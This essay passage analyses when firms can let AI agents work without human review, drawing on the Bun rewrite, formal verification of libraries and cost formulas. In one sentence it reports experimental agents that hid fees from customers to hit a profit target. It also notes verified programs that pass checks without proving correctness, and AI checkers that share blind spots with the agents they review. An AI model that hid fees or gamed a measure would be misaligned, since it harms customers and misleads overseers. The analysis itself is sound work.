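Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, far more than any other field. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

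That is about 48,600 lines a day. At one line per second, an engineer would need thirteen and a half hours a day to read the original code once, so supervising the agent can't have meant reading every line carefully. But as with the payroll program, software can compare the new version with the old one.

The rewrite doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It was far too long to be a narrow task, and an error in a program that other people rely on may be expensive. It belongs with human review because an engineer supervised the agent, but the saving came from how little time the engineer spent relative to the amount of code. The cost formulas assume a review cost for each result, whereas here one person supervised work that would otherwise have occupied many people. The rewrite is still a single success, and firms have less reason to publicize rewrites that fail.

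Adobe and the self-driving vehicle company Nuro use a milder version of this arrangement for everyday coding. Their engineers let Claude Code work without approving each action, then review the finished changes. According to Anthropic, business users of its new automated check complete about 25% more code changes than other users. People who choose the check may have been more productive anyway, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value.

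### Cost or caution?

A list of places where firms use agents can't show whether those firms are following the cost argument or are merely nervous about a new technology. A firm that followed the cost argument would let agents work without review where failures were cheap or rare, and review everything else. A nervous firm would probably start in the same places. Either could follow the advice in Gartner's *The AI Agent Reality Check* (2026), which is to look for uses that are "dynamic but where the business impact of errors is low". That advice fits the argument about cheap failures but not the one about narrow, predictable tasks, since dynamic work is unpredictable.

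Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. If firms based their decisions on failure rates, autonomy should have jumped with each better model. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The gradual increase looks like caution wearing off with practice, but a firm that weighed the risks carefully would also extend autonomy gradually, because it has to learn an agent's failure rate from experience.

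The fall in VentureBeat's surveys is harder to explain by failure rates, because models were improving that summer. Firms might have learned that failures cost more than they had thought, which would justify keeping the reviewer, or they might have become more nervous. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because VentureBeat didn't ask what the failures had cost.

Some firms deploy agents without carefully weighing the risks. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026) reports that 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could assess them, and attributes this to competitive pressure. Rubrik, a data security company that supported the research, stands to benefit from such results. The announcement also says that 98% of organizations had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent, a figure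 so high that the definition of "disruptive" must be broad.

VentureBeat's June survey gives a more specific reason to doubt that firms are applying the break-even rule. Of the organizations that responded, 51% monitored only whether their agents were running, for example by tracking speed, cost and error messages, while 23% ran automated checks on whether the answers were right. Monitoring only whether an agent is running won't catch a confident wrong answer sent to a customer. Unless the firms in the first group audit the work in some other way, they don't know their agents' failure rates, and they may be leaving agents alone on work where failures are expensive and common.

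## Can firms make failure or checking cheap?

Firms can control much of what a failure costs them. A wrong credit note costs $1,000 partly because the wholesaler gives new customers generous credit from the first day. If it started them all on a small limit and raised the limit after they had paid a few bills, a wrong note might cost only $150. That is below the break-even loss of $160, so the wholesaler could drop the review, and its cost per note would fall from $17.40 to $8.50.

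Examples like this seriously challenge the claim that firms must keep human review wherever failures are neither cheap nor rare. They suggest that the categories only describe how firms arrange their work today. But rearranging work also costs money. Small credit limits drive away some good customers, and if the wholesaler loses more than $8.90 in profit per applicant as a result, it should keep its old limits and its reviewer.

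### Limiting the damage

Most ways of making failure cheap lower the loss per failure, L. For example, a firm can let the agent work in an isolated copy of a program or database, but the agent can't learn everything from a copy. If it tests prices in a simulated shop, it learns how simulated customers react, and real customers may react differently.

A staged release, in which the firm first applies a change to a few real cases, works well against large, obvious faults but poorly against rare or slow ones. Suppose an agent rewrites the formula for a shop's delivery charges, and the shop tries it on 1% of its 10,000 daily orders. If the formula overcharges every customer by $5, the first day's damage is $500 instead of $50,000. But if it goes wrong on only one order in a thousand, such as deliveries to small islands, the 100 trial orders have only about a 10% chance of including one.

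A spending cap of $500 a day ensures that an agent that misreads the returns policy can't cost the shop more than that in daily refunds. The cap doesn't limit what the agent tells people, though, so it could still give a thousand customers the wrong advice about returns. In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator and a group of banks and technology firms published a framework for broader safeguards. According to Liebau, it aims to verify and record what an agent proposes to do before the agent does it, and it relies on mandates with explicit bounds.

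An undo period lets a firm reverse a mistake, provided somebody notices it in time. A shop could hold every refund for 48 hours before paying it. If 1% of refunds are wrong, each wrong one costs $60, and the shop catches half of them during the hold, the delay saves an average of 30 cents per refund. But if the wait annoys customers enough to cost the shop 50 cents per refund in lost business, the shop would do better to pay at once.

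Insurance changes who bears the loss, but it doesn't make failures cheaper on average. In the earlier example where one wrong note in a thousand cost $500,000, those disasters cost an average of $25 per note. An insurer would have to charge more, perhaps $30, to cover its expenses. If human review caught 80% of the disasters, the insurer could charge $6, and the firm would pay $12 for review and insurance together instead of $30 for insurance alone. Insurance can save a small firm from bankruptcy, but if the insurer knows how well the firm checks its notes, the firm has as much reason to keep its reviewer as before.

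A supplier's guarantee works in a similar way. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell "Liability-as-a-Service", which means pricing, insuring and guaranteeing what agents do. A supplier sees its agent's failures across all its customers, so it can estimate the failure rate better than any one customer can. But a guarantee that only refunds a 99-cent fee hardly helps a shop that has lost $60. Unlike house fires, which mostly happen separately, agent failures can also affect many customers at once when a supplier updates its model, so guarantors will probably limit the total they pay out.

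### From tests to proofs

A firm can also make checking cheaper with automated tests, which cost almost nothing to run and so cut the review cost, r, nearly to zero. A test's detection rate depends on what its author thought to test. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), automated tools rarely detect logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. For example, a refund program that pays a customer twice doesn't crash, so a test that only looks for crashes will miss the bug. Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

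A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property. It can cover all possible inputs, not just the ones a test tries, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms every step. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a much cheaper way to verify software. Working with Theorem, a start-up, Anthropic had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The two companies turned the outcome each test checks for into a property that Claude could try to prove.

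EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work reportedly took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs along the way. Anthropic says some of the bugs Claude found had gone undetected for years.

Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for one project, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than 31 years to finish, but people don't have to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

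Retrying is also safer with a sound proof checker than with an ordinary test, which may eventually accept a wrong result. An agent can fail a thousand times without making its final proof any less reliable. The checker detects effectively 100% of failures that break the proved property, and each check takes little computing.

Writing a proof now takes people less work too. A team at Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fee. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* suggests that agents could now do more than 95% of that proof, leaving a person about a day's work.

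### Paying for the specification

People still have to state what the program should do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. The proofs can't show that these lines are correct, so people have to check or trust them. There is only one such line for every 250 lines of proof, but reading them all at a minute per line would still take almost 11 weeks of full-time work.

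Writing the specification can take longer than reading it. Most of the human labor in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* went into the formal statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. Checking them was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

A firm that uses proofs pays for most of the checking once, rather than for every result. If a specification for a payroll program costs $20,000 and an engineer's review of each change costs $200, the firm breaks even after 100 changes, as long as the rules on pay stay the same. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this approach to translation from one proof language to another. People define once how to generate the specification for each task, and software checks every translation. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification.

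The proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to single-threaded programs on a modeled processor with a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that they don't show the libraries are free of other bugs. For example, a currency conversion library could return wrong answers without ever crashing.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified but Vacuous* that a program can pass formal verification without any proof that its result is correct. They reproduced another team's method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and gave it 164 short programming problems with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal claim about what their result should be, and only 1.9% tied their proof to a definition in the specification. The others may still have been correct, but the verifier had confirmed more basic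 things about them, such as that they would eventually stop.

A proof can also be tied to a specification that is too weak. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result of zero or more. The program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass. In their own system, which rejects proofs that aren't tied to the specification, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. A firm that assumed verified programs never fail would never review them. At the wholesaler's review costs and a failure rate of 11.5%, review is worthwhile once a failure costs more than about $75.

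Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but Vempaty and colleagues' results support their argument.

### Work that only an expert can judge

For much office work, nobody can write a specification that a computer could check the result against. When Epoch AI's agents designed research projects, somebody with experience had to judge whether the experiments were worth running. Software can confirm that a proposal's arithmetic is right and that its sources exist. If that takes half an hour off a two-hour review by an expert who earns $150 an hour, the review cost falls by a quarter, from $300 to $225.

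The firm could replace the expert's judgment with something it can measure, such as the number of readers a report attracts. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that scores well on a measure but doesn't serve the purpose behind it. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, the agents that hid fees to reach a profit target produced something like this. Measuring the wrong thing can be worse than measuring nothing, because it gives the firm a reason to dismiss the expert.

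Catalini and colleagues also argue that some AI products became popular first because their output was easy to check. A person can judge a chat reply, a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, but an expert may need days to judge a business strategy and may still be wrong. Tests and proofs will therefore reduce the work of checking much faster in some occupations than in others, even if agents become equally good at both kinds of work.

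### A second model as the reviewer

For work without a formal specification, a firm can have another AI model check the results. This is cheap, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose an agent fails half the time, and half of its failures come from mistakes that the checker would also make. The checker misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, so it catches 45% of failures. Out of 100 results, it accepts the 50 right ones and about 27 wrong ones, so about 65% of the accepted results are right. The table compares this with a checker that doesn't share the agent's mistakes, assuming that neither checker rejects right answers.

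| Share of accepted results that are right | No shared blind spot | Half of failures in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 50% |
| One AI check | 91% | 65% |
| Two AI checks | 99% | 66% |

A second check removes most of the remaining errors when the two checkers have no blind spot in common. If they share one, the second checker will miss nearly all the errors the first one missed, and a manager who sees two models approve a result may trust it much more than they should.

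When the firm tests the checker, it may also fail to notice the overlap between the checker's mistakes and the agent's. If it plants only mistakes that the checker can recognize, it will measure a detection rate of 90% and expect 91% of accepted results to be right. A better test uses real mistakes by the agent that a customer or employee found later. The firm can reduce the overlap by using another company's model as the checker, or by giving the checker the original documents instead of the agent's summary. Models from different companies may have learned from much the same text, so the firm should still measure the overlap.

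Even a poor checker can be worth using if it is cheap enough. Suppose the wholesaler pays ten cents for an AI check that catches 45% of wrong notes. The check pays for itself once a wrong note costs more than about $14, so even the sales team should use it. On credit notes, it lowers the cost of the unsupervised agent from $51 to about $29, still well above the $17.40 it costs with human review.

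The credit team does best with both AI and human checks. If a person reads only the notes that pass the AI check and still catches 80% of the remaining errors, the cost falls to about $13 per note. Because the AI check leaves fewer errors to find, it also raises the loss per error at which human review pays for itself, from $160 to about $277. When the loss is between those figures, a firm that uses the AI check can drop human review. By the definitions used here, the agent is then fully autonomous, even though another model checks everything it does.

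### Is the claim a tautology?

A firm can test the rule that agents should be left alone where their failures cost little only if it sets the cost threshold in advance. If it decides afterward which failures were expensive, no result could count against the rule. For example, the wholesaler could predict that the unsupervised agent will be cheaper wherever a wrong note costs less than $160. It could then send out a random half of its notes without review for a few months and compare the total costs of the two halves.

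Such a trial can refute the estimates and factual claims that make the cost rule useful, though not the rule itself, which is arithmetic. Those claims are that narrow tasks fail less often, that people catch enough failures to justify their wages, and that much of a firm's work lies above the threshold. They could all be false, and the evidence for some of them is mixed. Nguyen and Fithian found that thirty-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones, which weakens the first claim where "narrow" means short. The testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which weakens the claim that people catch enough failures.

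### Work nobody would have paid for

The cost formulas compare an agent with an employee, but some work wouldn't get done at all without agents. Few firms, for example, would have spent years of expert time on proofs for 123 free software libraries. The alternative in such cases is to leave the work undone, which costs nothing, so the firm should compare the agent's cost with the value of a correct result.

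Suppose the wholesaler could use background notes on companies that haven't applied to become customers, and a correct note is worth $5 as a source of new business. An employee's note costs $40 and a supervised agent's costs at least $7.40, so both cost more than the note is worth. The unsupervised agent costs $1 per note and gets 95% of them right, so it makes money as long as a wrong note costs the wholesaler less than $75.

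Agents can therefore pay off on far more work than a list of existing jobs would suggest. Most of this additional work is still consistent with the claim, because it pays only where failures are cheap. But the advice to keep human review everywhere else doesn't hold for it. If a wrong note cost $200, the wholesaler would lose money even with a supervised agent, though less than with an unsupervised one, so it should leave those notes unwritten.

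### Prices below cost

Some of these gains may depend on prices that won't last. Liebau cites reports that OpenAI was heading for losses of around $14 billion in 2026, and argues that AI is being sold at a discount. This makes both the work and the checking look cheaper than they are, since an AI does the checking too. A company's overall loss is weak evidence that it sells each answer below cost, because the loss also includes the cost of developing new models. But firms can still follow Liebau's advice and repeat their calculations at higher prices.

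If model fees rose fivefold, the unsupervised agent would still write a sales note for $6, including the cost of failures, compared with about $40 for an employee. The notes on companies that haven't applied would lose money, because each would cost $5 and be worth $4.75 on average. The AI check would cost 50 cents and save money only if a wrong note cost more than about $32, so the sales team would drop it. The objection is therefore strongest for new, low-value work and for AI reviewers, and much weaker where an agent replaces an hour of someone's time.

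### How fast will the boundaries move?

Forecasters disagree about how long today's boundaries will last. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

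If predictions of rapid AI progress are right, failure rates could fall across most office work within a year or two, and human review might no longer be worth its cost, even where failures are expensive. A reviewer who knows less than the agent will catch few of its mistakes and may ruin more results than they fix.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. If that chasm persists, firms may soon be able to stop reviewing an agent's work on payroll software but still need to review its work on business strategy.

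The two forecasts partly concern different terms in the cost formulas. Better models lower the failure rate, p, but they don't automatically lower the cost of setting up an agent or change who is liable for its mistakes. Some changes in how firms work can still happen quickly. Anthropic shifted how much autonomy many of its customers allow by changing a default setting, and agents can write some of the tests and specifications that make their own work easier to check.

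Learning how often a new agent fails takes longer, especially for a small firm. The credit team needs 394 clean notes in a row before it can safely drop its review. A wholesaler with 1,000 applicants a month could collect them in 12 days. One with 50 applicants a month would need about eight months, and the model's supplier would probably have replaced it by then.
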